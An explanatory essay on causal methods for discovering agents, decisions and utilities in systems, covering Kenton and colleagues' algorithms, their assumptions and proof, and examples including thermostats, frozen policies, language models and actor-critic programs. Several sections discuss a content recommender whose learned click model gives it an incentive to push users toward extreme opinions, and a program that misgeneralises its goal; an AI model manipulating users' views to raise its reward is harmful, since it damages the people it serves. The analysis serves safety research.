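Under this test, a variable with no children in the model can never be a decision, because there is nothing to cut and any response it had before the cut will remain afterwards. This matters for one of the paper's more practical examples, a system that recommends content. Such a system may push people towards extreme views because people with extreme views are easier to predict. Everitt and several co-authors had earlier proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead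 of for actual clicks. They argued that the system would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

Kenton and colleagues ask where the click model comes from. Developers commonly fit it to past user data, in which case a change in how people react to recommendations will change its predictions. So there is an arrow from the mechanism for people's later opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks. Predicted clicks have no children, so they don't become a decision, but the arrow remains as an ordinary one. Another arrow leads from the mechanism for predicted clicks to the recommender's policy. The two arrows mean that the policy adapts to how recommendations change people, so the claim that the system has no incentive to change opinions may be wrong. If the predictions come from a fixed formula, the first arrow disappears and the earlier analysis may still hold. The original diagram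 didn't distinguish these two cases.

### Reading off the labels

Algorithm 2 turns the finished graph into a game graph. It needs only the terminal edges and the arrows between quantities:

1. For each terminal edge, label the variable whose mechanism the edge enters as a decision, and the variable whose mechanism the edge leaves as a utility.
2. Label every other quantity as a chance variable.
3. Put any decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect, directly or through one another, in the same agent.
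4. Drop the mechanisms and keep the arrows between quantities.

The only terminal edge in the mouse example runs from the cheese rule to the decision rule. So D is a decision, U is a utility, X is a chance variable, and there is one agent. A modeller would have drawn the same game graph by intuition, but here each label rests on something an experimenter could check.

Step 3 ignores non-terminal edges between mechanisms, which matters when agents react to each other. Suppose two rival firms each set a price and earn a profit, and each firm's pricing policy responds to the other's. Firm A responds to firm B's policy only because B's price affects A's profit. If the experimenter makes profits ignore B's price, A stops responding to B's policy, so the edge between the two policies is not terminal. The terminal edges connect each price only to its own firm's profit, and the algorithm correctly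 finds two agents. The paper gives cases where this grouping goes wrong, such as two agents that share one utility.

The algorithm can also output a graph with no agents. In the paper's example, X causes Y and Y causes Z, and none of the three mechanisms responds to any other. Without arrows between mechanisms, the graph has no terminal edges, so the algorithm outputs an ordinary causal graph with three chance variables.

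Jørgensen and colleagues need an extra condition to get this result. They call a mechanism an agent if it always responds rationally to some utility function. As they point out, this makes everything an agent, including the rock, because any behaviour is optimal under a utility function that values every outcome equally. To exclude such cases, they define a "non-trivial" agent, whose behaviour must differ between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The algorithms of Kenton and colleagues don't need this condition, because a policy that never changes has no incoming arrows to label.

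Algorithm 2 loses some information. The recommender's game graph omits the arrow into the mechanism for predicted clicks. Kenton and colleagues also give a third algorithm, which converts a game graph to a mechanised graph. They prove that converting a mechanised graph to a game graph and back recovers the original only under certain conditions, including that every mechanism with an incoming arrow also has an incoming terminal edge. The recommender fails this condition. They conclude that an analysis of incentives based on the game graph alone is reliable only when no variables other than decisions have mechanisms with incoming arrows.

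### The five assumptions

The paper's central result, Theorem 1, concerns a system that really is a game, with agents, decisions and utilities. It says that running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 on such a system returns its true game graph, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, with at least one of each, and no other agent's group connects to it. Two variables connect when a decision affects a utility along a path that doesn't pass through another of the same agent's utilities.
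2. Every agent plays a best response in every situation it could face, whatever the experimenter has done to the mechanisms.
3. Agents break ties in a fixed way. If several decision rules are equally good everywhere, the agent always picks the one that comes first in its own fixed order.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can give any variable any deterministic rule.

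The second assumption implies that the agent finds out about each intervention, since it couldn't otherwise respond optimally. It also excludes agents that adapt slowly or only approximately.

The purpose test depends on the third. Cutting a decision off from its effects makes all options equally good, so the experimenter sees how the agent behaves when its choice doesn't matter. The bandit program that stays with an arm after a payout and switches after a failure passes if it picks its first arm at random. When payouts no longer depend on the arm, it picks arm A in round two half the time, however often the machines pay out. If it always starts on arm A, it picks A again in round two when both arms always pay, and switches to B when neither ever pays. Its policy then responds to the payoff rule even though its choice makes no difference, so the purpose test removes the terminal label and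 the algorithm finds no agent. This happens even though both versions of the program learn from payouts in the same way.

### Sketch of the proof

The proof first shows that the arrows between quantities are correct. An arrow into a decision means that the agent has the information when deciding, whether or not the agent uses it. Assumption 5 lets the experimenter impose a decision rule that uses the information, so every such arrow shows up in the experiment.

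Every true decision also gets the right label. By assumption 1, some path leads from the decision to one of its agent's utilities. The experimenter makes each variable along the path copy the one before it, and makes everything else ignore the decision, so that only one choice earns a reward. When the experimenter swaps the rewards, the agent switches, by assumption 2. It still switches when the experimenter cuts the utility off from its children, which satisfies the value test. Cutting the decision off from its children makes every option equally good, so by assumption 3 the agent never switches, which satisfies the purpose test. This construction also labels the utility.

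The proof must also show that no variable gets a label it shouldn't have. For utilities, there is a substantive argument. Suppose a variable that is not a utility had a terminal edge into some decision rule. The agent would change its policy only if the change in the variable's mechanism affected the expected utility of its options. With every other mechanism fixed, that mechanism could affect utility only through the variable. But the variable is not a utility, and the value test has cut it off from its children, so it can't affect utility.

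If a variable is not a decision, its mechanism has no incoming terminal edges under assumption 4, so Algorithm 2 won't label the variable a decision.

Finally, the terminal edges are exactly the links between decisions and utilities described in assumption 1, with their direction reversed. Each agent's links form one connected group, separate from every other agent's, so the algorithm assigns the variables to the right agents.

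### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 assumes that a system has a true game graph and shows that the experiments recover it. A modeller who draws the wrong graph for a system of agents would therefore discover the mistake by running them. But the theorem doesn't establish whether a puzzling system, such as a trained network, has a true game graph. Similarly, a proof that a statistical method recovers the slope of a straight line doesn't establish whether the data lie on a line.

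Assumption 4 does the most to separate agents from everything else, and the theorem takes it as given. The purpose test excludes the worn rock even without Assumption 4, but other things can pass both tests.

Suppose an experimenter drops a ball into a bowl many times and records its horizontal resting position and its depth below the ceiling. The shape of the bowl fixes how depth depends on position. If the experimenter reshapes the bowl so its lowest point is further left, the ball comes to rest further left. Depth has no children, so the response passes the value test. To cut depth off from position, the experimenter replaces the bowl with a flat tray, so every position is equally deep. Lowering the tray doesn't change the ball's horizontal position. The response has disappeared, as the purpose test requires, so the algorithms label the ball's position a decision and its depth a utility.

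Assumption 4 excludes the ball by stating that only real decisions have such edges, but it gives no way to check this. I think the modeller was wrong to treat the bowl's shape as a mechanism. If someone changes the bowl for one round only, the ball responds in that same round, whereas the bandit can't respond to a new payoff rule until it has experienced it. So the shape belongs among the ordinary quantities, with an arrow to the resting place, and the ball's rule (settle at the lowest point) never changes. Algorithm 1 doesn't check whether a response needed earlier rounds, so the modeller has to notice the mistake before running it.

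Kenton and colleagues also describe weaker conditions, under which Algorithm 2 still finds a decision but may wrongly label other variables as decisions too:

- The model includes the agent's utility, or at least some variable on the path from the decision to it.
- The agent cares enough about that variable for its mechanism to shape the agent's behaviour.
- The experimenter can make some change that alters the agent's best policy.
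- The experimenter makes the change in a way the policy can respond to.

These conditions are far more realistic, since they don't require perfect optimisation or access to every possible rule. Under them, a finding of no agent is stronger evidence than a finding of one, because the errors Kenton and colleagues warn about are false positives. The list of conditions may still be too short. The bandit that always starts on arm A appears to meet all four, but it still loses its label under the purpose test.

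### What it would take to run the procedure

For the mouse, with only deterministic rules, leave-one-out discovery makes at most 2,752 comparisons across the 30 pairs of variables, and many reuse the same data. An experimenter needs only 16 training runs, one for each cell of the table above, to learn how the mouse's policy responds to everything else.

Larger models need far more runs, even when each quantity has only two possible rules. In a model with 20 quantities, the 1,560 ordered pairs behind Zachary Kenton's estimate are manageable. But the 19 mechanisms besides a given policy have 2^19 = 524,288 combinations of settings, and showing that the policy doesn't depend on one of them could require a separate training run for each combination. Arrows that exist are often quick to find, because the search for a pair stops at the first difference. Most of the runs go to confirming that arrows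 are missing, and even the mouse example has 23 missing arrows.

According to the paper, leave-one-out is not the most efficient method. There are faster methods for the part of the graph without loops and others that can handle loops, but the faster methods usually require extra assumptions. Kenton also suggested merging variables when the computation would take too long. He expected merging to usually preserve whether a system contains any agent, but not how many agents it contains or which variables are decisions. He said he had no results on this yet.

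One criticism of the proposal is that causal discovery tends to break down in practice when a system is noisy and has many variables, because it requires so many statistical tests. The theorem assumes exact distributions, but an experimenter has only samples. Suppose random variation gives each comparison a 1% chance of showing a difference that isn't there. Checking for a direct arrow from the cheese rule to the mouse's position can take 192 comparisons, and the experimenter draws the arrow if any one of them shows a difference. If the errors are independent, the chance of drawing a false arrow is 1 − 0.99^192, or about 85%. This particular arrow would also stop Algorithm 1 with an error, since a mechanism may point only to its own quantity or to other mechanisms. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false arrows, but each comparison would then need more data.

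Nobody seems to have published a run of the two algorithms on a learning system, real or simulated. In all the paper's examples, the modeller knows the equations, calculates by hand what an optimal agent would do under each intervention, and reads off the result, as we did with the table. These calculations show that the definitions give sensible answers for ideal agents, but not that a program trained by trial and error would respond cleanly enough for the tests to work. Sixteen training runs of a simulated mouse would be a small first experiment.

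In the discussion of the post by Kenton and colleagues, Everitt defended the work as mainly conceptual. He qualified this when a commenter pointed out how often experiments and empirical data come up in the paper. He said that an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment is "not possible, at least not yet", but that it is important that someone could run the experiment in principle.

*Unsupervised agent discovery* comes closest to a working detector, but takes a different approach. It groups variables into clusters according to how they behave, then checks whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, a set of boundary variables that screens off the inside from the outside. This method counts several solar panels in different places as a single agent if they respond to sunlight in the same way. The adaptation rule would not count even one such panel as an agent if its response to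 sunlight is fixed, because a fixed response is an ordinary arrow between quantities and no policy ever changes.

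## Deciding whether training belongs inside the agent

A thermostat, like a solar panel, responds in a fixed way. It switches the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room instead. The thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the room would get colder and the heater would stay on. The thermostat is not an agent, because its policy stays the same even when the switch has the opposite effect.

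Designers who knew that the heater would cool the room would have built a thermostat that switches on when the room is warm. If the design process counts as part of the system, the policy adapts. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat together with its creation process is an agent, although the thermostat alone is not.

They reach the same two conclusions for reinforcement learning. Suppose developers train a program to play the mouse on ice. It learns to go right and gets the cheese 70% of the time. They then stop training and freeze its policy, so the program no longer changes. If an experimenter now puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten, the frozen program still goes right and gets the cheese 30% of the time. Retraining would produce a program that goes left and gets it 70% of the time. So the training process counts as an agent, but the frozen policy generally does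 not.

The thermostat verdict holds even though thermostats correct errors, because the adaptation rule requires a change in how the system responds. If someone opens a window, the thermostat brings the temperature back up, which cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, treats as a basic form of purposeful behaviour. But the open window changes only the temperature, and the thermostat responds to the temperature in the same way as always.

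The useful verdict depends on the question. We have to mention the designers of thermostats to explain why thermostats are good at keeping rooms warm. But if we want to predict what a thermostat will do when someone connects it to an altered heater, we have to leave the designers out, unless they are going to replace the thermostat.

Kenton and colleagues think that the creation process often belongs in the picture when the aim is to detect goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Including training helps explain where the behaviour comes from, but it can mislead us about what a trained system will do next. Suppose a program can see the cheese, and the cheese is on the right in every training episode. Going right and going to the cheese earn the same rewards, so training could produce either policy. If the experimenter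 puts the cheese on the left and trains again, the new program will go left, whichever policy the old one had learned. The procedure therefore identifies getting the cheese as the goal even if the old program had only learned to go right.

The two frozen policies would still behave differently the first time the cheese was on the left. A program that had learned to go to the cheese would find it, while one that had learned to go right would move away from it, a failure AI researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Unlike retraining, moving the cheese for a single episode with the program's policy frozen can reveal which policy it has learned.

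### Proper agents

In the discussion under the post by Kenton and colleagues, Everitt suggested a category of "proper agents", which are agents in themselves and don't just inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He thought an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify. He described these thoughts as half-developed, and the paper doesn't define the category.

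One way to test whether a system is a proper agent would be to change what its actions do, prevent anyone from modifying or replacing it, and see whether its policy changes. An ordinary thermostat fails this test. A thermostat that checked whether the room got warmer after it switched the heater on, and reversed its rule if the room got colder, would pass. The designers would have written that checking procedure too, so a proper agent can be entirely the work of its designers, provided it can revise its policy without them.

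The test is harder to apply to a program that its operators retrain every night on the day's data. The program adapts by itself if the retraining software is part of it, but if that software belongs to the operators, they remake the program every night. We have to know where the system ends to choose between these descriptions, and we hoped the rule would tell us that. The question is becoming practical. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), for example, compares adapting deployed agents by updating their weights (the numbers that training sets) with adapting them by updating the text they work from.

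Leventov objected to counting an agent's creation process as part of the agent. He wrote that most readers think of agents as physical systems, and that a thermostat and its design history form a single object only if any collection of things and processes counts as an object. He also found "learned policy" ambiguous, because it could mean an abstract description of behaviour or the stored file that encodes it, and neither sounded to him like an agent.

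This is a fair complaint about the wording, but it matters less for the procedure, which labels the position of the switch a decision and the room's temperature a utility, and never labels the combination of a thermostat and its designers. But the graph doesn't show who makes the decision, which is often what people want to know. A customer who asks whether a product is an agent learns little from being told that it is one if we count the manufacturer.

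### Telling a language model that its actions have new effects

A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, like a frozen policy, but it may act differently as soon as a user tells it that its actions now have different consequences.

Suppose a language model controls a heating system in which command A warms the room and command B cools it. The room is cold, the model has instructions to warm it, and it sends A. Then an engineer swaps the wires and sends the model a message saying so, and the model sends B. Whether the model has changed its policy depends on how we treat the message.

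Suppose the message is treated as an ordinary input. The quantities are then the message, the command and the resulting temperature, with an arrow from the message to the command. The mechanism for the command is the model's way of turning messages into commands, which the weights fix. To test for an arrow from the wiring to this mechanism, the experimenter swaps the wires and holds everything else constant, including the message. The model still sends A, and the room gets colder. Even if the experimenter changes the message, the model follows the same rule of sending whichever command the message describes as warming the room. No arrow enters the mechanism for the command, so the procedure finds no agent.

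This treatment has another problem if the messages are always accurate. The wiring is the mechanism for the temperature, but it would also influence the message. The definition allows each quantity only one mechanism, so Algorithm 1 would stop with an error. The modeller could avoid this by making the wiring a quantity, with arrows to both the message and the temperature. But then swapping the wires would no longer be a mechanism intervention, and the model would be like a mouse that sees where the cheese is before it moves.

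**The message as news of a changed mechanism.** Here the model learns of the intervention through the message, as the mouse does through repeated trials, and the message isn't a variable in the graph. The mechanism for the command is the model's way of choosing commands given everything it already knows. When the engineer swaps the wires and announces the change, this mechanism changes from "send A in the cold" to "send B in the cold", so there is an arrow from the wiring to the policy.

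Temperature has no children in the graph, so the arrow passes the value test. For the purpose test, the engineer disconnects both commands, puts the heating on a timer and tells the model about the change. If the model then sends the same command whether the timer keeps the room hot or cold, the arrow is terminal and the procedure finds an agent. If the model still sends A when the timer keeps the room cold and B when it keeps the room hot, perhaps out of habit, the arrow is not terminal.

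Kenton and colleagues seem committed to allowing this second treatment. They say their method reliably classifies humans as agents, and that it is easy to tell a human in natural language about a change in the consequences of an action. If it is fair to inform a human this way, it should be fair to inform a language model this way too.

Treating every message as an ordinary input would also rule out too much. The bandit program runs the same code throughout, so if its whole record of arms and payouts counted as an input, its rule would never change and it wouldn't be an agent. We could describe a person in the same way, as a fixed function from everything they have experienced to what they do next. Fixed weights alone therefore don't disqualify a language model. The test is whether information from earlier rounds can affect the choice, and the modeller decides where a round begins, as with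 the commuter and the road sign.

This more generous treatment doesn't turn everything into an agent. Suppose we leave the thermostat's temperature reading out of the graph, as we left out the message. If the heater starts to cool the room, the thermostat will end up always on, so its switching responds to the change. But if we put the heater on a timer, the thermostat will still switch on when the timer keeps the room cold and off when it keeps the room hot. The purpose test therefore rules it out as an agent, as it did the worn rock.

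The table shows how the verdicts change as the modeller allows more ways for a policy to change.

| System | Only what it observes in the current round | Also its own memory | Also redesign or retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | not an agent | not an agent | agent |
| Frozen policy without memory | not an agent | not an agent | agent |
| Bandit program that picks its first arm at random | not an agent | agent | agent |
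| Language model with fixed weights | not an agent | depends on the tests | agent |
| Person | not an agent | agent | agent |

Everitt's proper agents are the systems that already count as agents in the middle column. The left-hand column is artificial when applied to a person, because we have to imagine someone who carries nothing over from one occasion to the next.

Leventov's objection that reflective agents can change their policy after a single event also applies here. He added that other agents who know this will take it into account. A model that gets no message but notices at the seventh command that the room is getting colder might reverse its choices from the eighth command on. The modeller could treat each command as a separate round, but would then need either a separate policy for each command or a merged policy that doesn't show when the change happened.

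### Experiments on deployed models

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tested whether language models with fixed weights can learn from rewards in their prompts, which researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. They gave a model a problem, scored its answer, and set the same problem again with all its earlier answers and scores in the prompt. In one task, the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Over 50 attempts at each of 100 problems, GPT-4.1 solved 90% at least once, even though it scored its own answers. Picking the best of many independent attempts solved only 49%. Performance fell when the researchers removed the scores or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt.

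Song and colleagues also describe an earlier result by Laskin and colleagues that is closer to what the adaptation rule requires. Laskin and colleagues trained a network on bandit problems, fixed its weights, and then tested it on new problems in which the best arms were the opposite of those in training. Its choices still improved as its record of the new problem grew. The network seems to be one of the exceptions to the verdict that frozen policies are not agents.

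Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) are much more sceptical in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* They repeated this kind of experiment but reversed the scores, so that good attempts appeared bad and bad ones good. A system that pursued high scores should then do no better than one with no record of earlier attempts, and perhaps worse. Instead, on two sets of programming problems and a text-based science game, a model with 9 billion weights did nearly as well with reversed scores as with true ones. Replacing the scores with random ones or removing them also made little difference.

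They also ran six models on 30 problems from each of the two programming sets, which gives 360 model-problem combinations. In each, they showed the model the same five earlier attempts with true, random or reversed scores. Seeing earlier attempts with true scores improved the results in 147 cases. True scores worked better than both random and reversed scores in only 14 of those, about one in ten.

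Most of the effect seems to come from copying. Including a model's worst earlier attempt in the prompt raised the average log-probability per token of writing it again by 0.416 (a token is a word or part of a word). Attaching a score changed this figure by at most 0.058, or about 14% of the effect. The changes matched what a reward-seeker would do, since a true low score made the model less likely to repeat the bad attempt and a false high score made it more likely. But moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt had a much larger effect, raising the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

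Reversing the scores tests the adaptation rule better than removing them, because removing a score takes information away, whereas reversing it changes which actions lead to reward. The result still doesn't show that these models have no goals. The prompts asked for working code, and a model that aims to write working code has good reason to ignore a score that favours broken code. In that case the score is the wrong candidate for the utility. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether the models fail to read the scores or read them and follow their own preferences.

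The disagreement with Song and colleagues about removing scores is harder to explain. They mostly used larger models and explicitly told them to explore or to build on their best attempts. Kwon and colleagues found that such instructions made little difference, but they did not test models with more than 100 billion weights. One of the conditions without scores in *Reward Is Enough* also told the model always to try something different, so it changed both the scores and the instructions.

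Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked a different question, which is how fully models use their abilities to pursue a goal in their prompt. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of blocks, with 30 runs of each task. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an imprecise instrument. The researchers tested separately how well each model could estimate a block's height, then simulated the towers it would build if it made full use of that ability. The score is:

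goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

If random towers average 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would give 17 cm, and the model's own towers average 16.5 cm, the model scores 0.75. Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when height estimation was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

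Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse. A system that acts for the sake of its effects should make less effort when told that its answer has none. But the second prompt also encourages the model to slack off, and the experiment can't separate the two influences. None of the tasks tested whether a model would switch to a different policy when the same actions began to have different effects. The models tested date from spring 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

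*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests that changed the environment. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, but goal-like cues unrelated to the task affected its behaviour. Announcing a mechanism intervention in words may therefore change the policy, even if the policy doesn't depend on the consequences described.

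The heating example could be turned into a direct test. An experimenter would swap the wires, tell the model, and compare its commands before and after. They would also repeat the comparison with the commands disconnected and the model told so. They would run both comparisons with several phrasings of each message to check whether wording affected the results. A model that changed its commands only when they worked would meet the definition. The test would not settle whose goal the model was pursuing, since the instruction to warm the room came from the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note the same limitation in their own work, which measures how well models pursue goals given in the prompt, not goals acquired in training.

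### A recommender that learns from its users

Which parts keep learning also matters for the recommender system that is rewarded for predicted clicks. Fitting those predictions to past user data can undermine the safety claim that the system has no incentive to change people's opinions, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose users who see a calm article keep their opinions and click on three articles in the following week. Users who see a provocative article click on two if their opinions stay the same and six if they become more extreme. If provocative articles make a fraction s of users more extreme, the average number of clicks after a provocative article is:

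2(1 − s) + 6s = 2 + 4s

A click model fitted to these records predicts three clicks for a calm article and 2 + 4s for a provocative one. The recommender chooses the calm article if s is 0.1, when the provocative one is predicted to get 2.4 clicks, and the provocative article if s is 0.5, when it is predicted to get 4. The recommender's inputs include only the user's original opinions, but its policy still changes when s passes 0.25 because the predictions already include the effect of changed opinions.

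The mechanised graph has a path from later opinions, through predicted clicks, to the policy. Kenton and colleagues say we can interpret this path as the system influencing people in a goal-directed way. No arrow runs directly from the mechanism for later opinions to the policy, so if an experimenter holds the predictions fixed, the policy doesn't respond to how people change. A modeller who ignores how the predictions came about will therefore miss the influence.

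Developers could instead use a formula that estimates how many clicks each article would get if the user's opinions stayed the same. The predictions would be three and two clicks for every value of s, so the recommender would always choose the calm article and the safety claim would still hold.

Freezing the click model is not enough. Suppose the developers fit it while s is 0.5 and never update it. If people later become harder to influence, the predictions won't change, so an experimenter who starts after the model is fitted will find no arrow from people's reactions to the predictions. The graph will match the one for the safe formula. But the recommender will keep choosing provocative articles because it learned from a period when they changed people's opinions. Leaving the training out hides the problem in this system, although including it hid the problem in the program that learned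 to go right.

Leventov raised a related problem with the original diagram, which treats the system's model of the user's original opinions as an ordinary quantity. He argued that the model is clearly a mechanism, since it represents how those opinions come about. A learned model can be hard to place because it is both a product of earlier data and an input to the current recommendation.

### A hidden unit in a neural network

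Training also adjusts the internal parts of a network, and the rule might label some of them decisions. Kenton and colleagues don't discuss this case, so what follows is an unpublished derivation from their definitions.

The smallest possible two-layer network has one hidden unit, which passes a value from one layer to the next. In this example, the input x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the hidden unit computes h = ax, and the output is y = bh, where a and b are the weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the output equal to cx, where c is a target the engineer chooses, so the error is (y − cx)². The mechanism for the hidden unit is a, the mechanism for the output is b, and the mechanism for the error is the rule that contains c.

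Since x² is always 1, the average error is (ab − c)². Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. For a, each step is:

new a = a − 2rb(ab − c)

where r is the step size. Suppose the experimenter holds b at 1, sets r to 0.25 and starts a at 0.5. Each step then moves a halfway towards c. If c is 1, a goes to 0.75, then 0.875, and settles at 1. If c is −1, a goes to −0.25, then −0.625, and settles at −1. So the hidden unit's mechanism responds to the mechanism for the error.

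The error has no children, so this arrow passes the value test. For the purpose test, the experimenter makes the output ignore the hidden unit, for example by fixing the output at 0. Changing a then no longer affects the error, so gradient descent leaves a at 0.5 whether c is 1 or −1. Because a no longer responds to c, the arrow is terminal. The procedure labels the hidden unit a decision and the error a utility (more exactly, a quantity the system tries to keep low).

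The output is a decision by the same argument. If the experimenter holds a at 1, b settles at c, but if the error ignores the output, b stays where it started. The network therefore has two decisions. Both connect to the same utility, so the procedure assigns them to one agent. In a network with a thousand hidden units, every unit whose weights are trained in this way would be a decision.

Calling a hidden unit a decision means only that something adjusts the unit because of its effect on the error, as happens during training. If the engineer kept a at its random starting value and trained only b, the hidden unit would no longer be a decision, even if the output depended on it just as much.

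The result also depends on starting every training run from the same weights. Suppose the experimenter trains one network with c = 1 and another with c = −1, and only then makes the output ignore the hidden unit. Further training would leave a at 1 in one network and −1 in the other. Under the purpose test, this difference would remove the label.

Researchers often study a trained network by replacing the value of a hidden unit while the network processes a single input. This object-level intervention can show that the unit affects the output, but it leaves a and b unchanged, so such experiments could never lead the procedure to label the unit a decision.

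## Deciding whether several parts are one agent

Algorithm 2 treats each cluster of decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges as one agent. Two decisions therefore belong to the same agent if they share a utility or if a chain of shared utilities links them. The thousand hidden units of a trained network, for example, count as one agent because they all share one utility, the error.

A cluster can contain only some of a person's decisions. If someone picks a sandwich for its taste and a train for its speed, no utility connects the two decisions, so the algorithm counts two agents. Kenton and colleagues exclude such cases through Assumption 1, which requires each agent's decisions and utilities to form one connected group. They argue that if no utility connected a person's decisions, no experiment could show whether one agent or two had made them.

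Each decision also belongs to exactly one cluster, so the algorithm can't describe a company as an agent made up of smaller agents. This restriction is a problem even for a common kind of reinforcement learning program.

### An actor and a critic

In an actor-critic program, one part (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues analyse a version with a single step, which has six variables:

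- A is the actor's action, 0 or 1.
- S is the state that results, 0 or 1.
- R is the reward, 0 or 1.
- Q is the critic's list of predicted rewards, one for each action.
- Y is the critic's prediction for the action taken, Q(A). This is the actor's utility.
- W is −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction matches the reward. This is the critic's utility.

Suppose action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.8, and action 0 leads there with probability 0.2. State 1 gives a reward with probability 0.9, and state 0 gives one with probability 0.1. The expected reward is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for action 1 and 0.26 for action 0. An accurate critic predicts these numbers, and the actor takes action 1.

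The experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions on the state. The critic's best predictions become 0.74 for action 0 and 0.26 for action 1, so there is an arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic's rule. To test for a similar arrow to the actor's rule, the experimenter has to hold every other mechanism fixed, including the critic's. The critic then still predicts 0.74 for action 1, and the actor still takes action 1 because its utility is the critic's prediction, so the state's mechanism influences the actor only through the critic.

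The arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic's rule is not terminal, because the critic stops responding once the reward no longer depends on the state. The only two terminal edges run from the mechanism for Y to the actor's rule and from the mechanism for W to the critic's rule. These edges form two separate clusters, so the procedure finds two agents. It labels the reward a chance variable, which neither agent pursues.

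But if we let both parts adapt after the swap, the program switches to action 0 and again collects a reward 74% of the time, so as a whole it adapts to where the reward is.

In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a worry about diagrams of this system in a private exchange that Kenton and colleagues report. Under the graphical test used in incentive analysis, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility. Christiano pointed out that a modeller could reasonably draw the critic as the only agent and the actor's action as a chance variable. The path from Q to W then runs only through Y and leaves out the state and the reward, so the test wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence either of them.

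Kenton and colleagues reply that their procedure would have prevented the mistake, since it finds two agents and the test is valid only for one. They add that capturing what the actor and critic do jointly would require a new notion of incentive. Such a notion is needed because applying the test to each agent separately gives the same false reassurance. The actor's path to its utility runs from A to Y and also bypasses the state and the reward.

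Kenton and colleagues also offer a coarser diagram with only three variables, in which the action affects the state and the state affects the reward. The action is a decision, the reward is its utility, and the state lies on the path between them, so the test gives the intuitive answer. An experimenter who left the critic out of the model would arrive at this diagram, because the critic would be free to adapt during the experiment. They call this diagram accurate but less detailed, but don't argue for this.

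### Two systems that the rule miscounts

Kenton and colleagues publish two examples in which breaking Assumption 1 makes Algorithm 2 return the wrong game graph.

One is the assistance game, a model of a robot that helps a person whose preference it does not observe. The person knows the preference and makes two decisions. The robot observes those decisions and makes two of its own. All four decisions affect a single utility, which the person and the robot share. Since each decision has a terminal edge from that utility, the decisions form one cluster, and the algorithm merges the person and the robot into one agent.

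Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is right in this case and only the grouping is wrong. They suggest a condition called sufficient recall might fix the grouping. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows among its decision rules contain no loop. Suppose a person raises one finger for tea and two for coffee, and a robot brings the drink. The best signal depends on how the robot reads signals, and the best reading depends on how the person signals, so the arrows between their rules form a loop. A single agent that remembered its own preference would have no such loop.

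The condition would also split some single agents. If I write myself a shopping note and then forget what I wanted, my rule for writing notes and my rule for reading them depend on each other just as the person's and the robot's do, so the condition would count me as two agents. That is a mistake if we think of an agent as a body, but not if we think of it as a decision-maker with one stock of information.

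In the other example, a player can affect its payoff only through another player's response. A supplier sends either good or poor parts, at the same cost to itself, and earns 5 whenever a retailer places an order. The retailer gains 3 by ordering good parts and loses 2 by ordering poor ones, but can't inspect the parts before ordering. In any single round, the quality of the parts doesn't affect what the supplier earns. Over many rounds, a policy of sending good parts brings orders, so the supplier has a good reason to adopt it.

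The procedure misses this. To test whether the supplier's policy responds to how the supplier earns money, the experimenter fixes the retailer's policy. But quality can affect the supplier's income only through the retailer's policy. With that policy fixed, the supplier's policy never responds, so there is no terminal edge. The algorithm labels the quality and the supplier's income as chance variables and finds only one agent, the retailer.

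Assumption 2 requires a best response that takes the other agents' policies as given. A supplier that builds a reputation instead chooses its policy by considering how the retailer's policy will change. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to do this.

### When a coarser model is a correct one

Jørgensen and colleagues supply the missing argument for the coarse actor-critic diagram. They ask whether treating a group as a single agent correctly predicts what the group does.

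The definition of an agent starts from a rationality relation, which lists, for each setting of the other mechanisms, the policies that an agent with a given utility function might adopt. Under best-response rationality, these are the policies with the highest expected utility. A mechanism is an agent, relative to a rationality relation and a utility function, if in every setting its policy is on the list for that setting.

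Every policy is optimal under a constant utility function, so assuming one never leads to a false prediction. The requirement that a non-trivial agent's behaviour must vary with the other mechanisms excludes the ordinary rock in the pipe, but not the worn rock. The worn rock's size responds to the pipe's width, and any response is optimal under a constant utility. The definition has no equivalent of the purpose test. To say something interesting, we have to claim that a system is an agent relative to a particular utility, such as reward.

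The next step is to say when a coarse model correctly describes a detailed one. Jørgensen and colleagues call this a mechanised abstraction, and it has three ingredients:

- **An alignment** states which detailed variables make up each coarse variable. No detailed variable can belong to two coarse ones, but some can belong to none.
- **A translation of values**, τ, turns the values of the detailed variables into values of the coarse ones.
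- **A translation of interventions**, ω, turns changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the coarse ones. Some detailed changes may have no translation.

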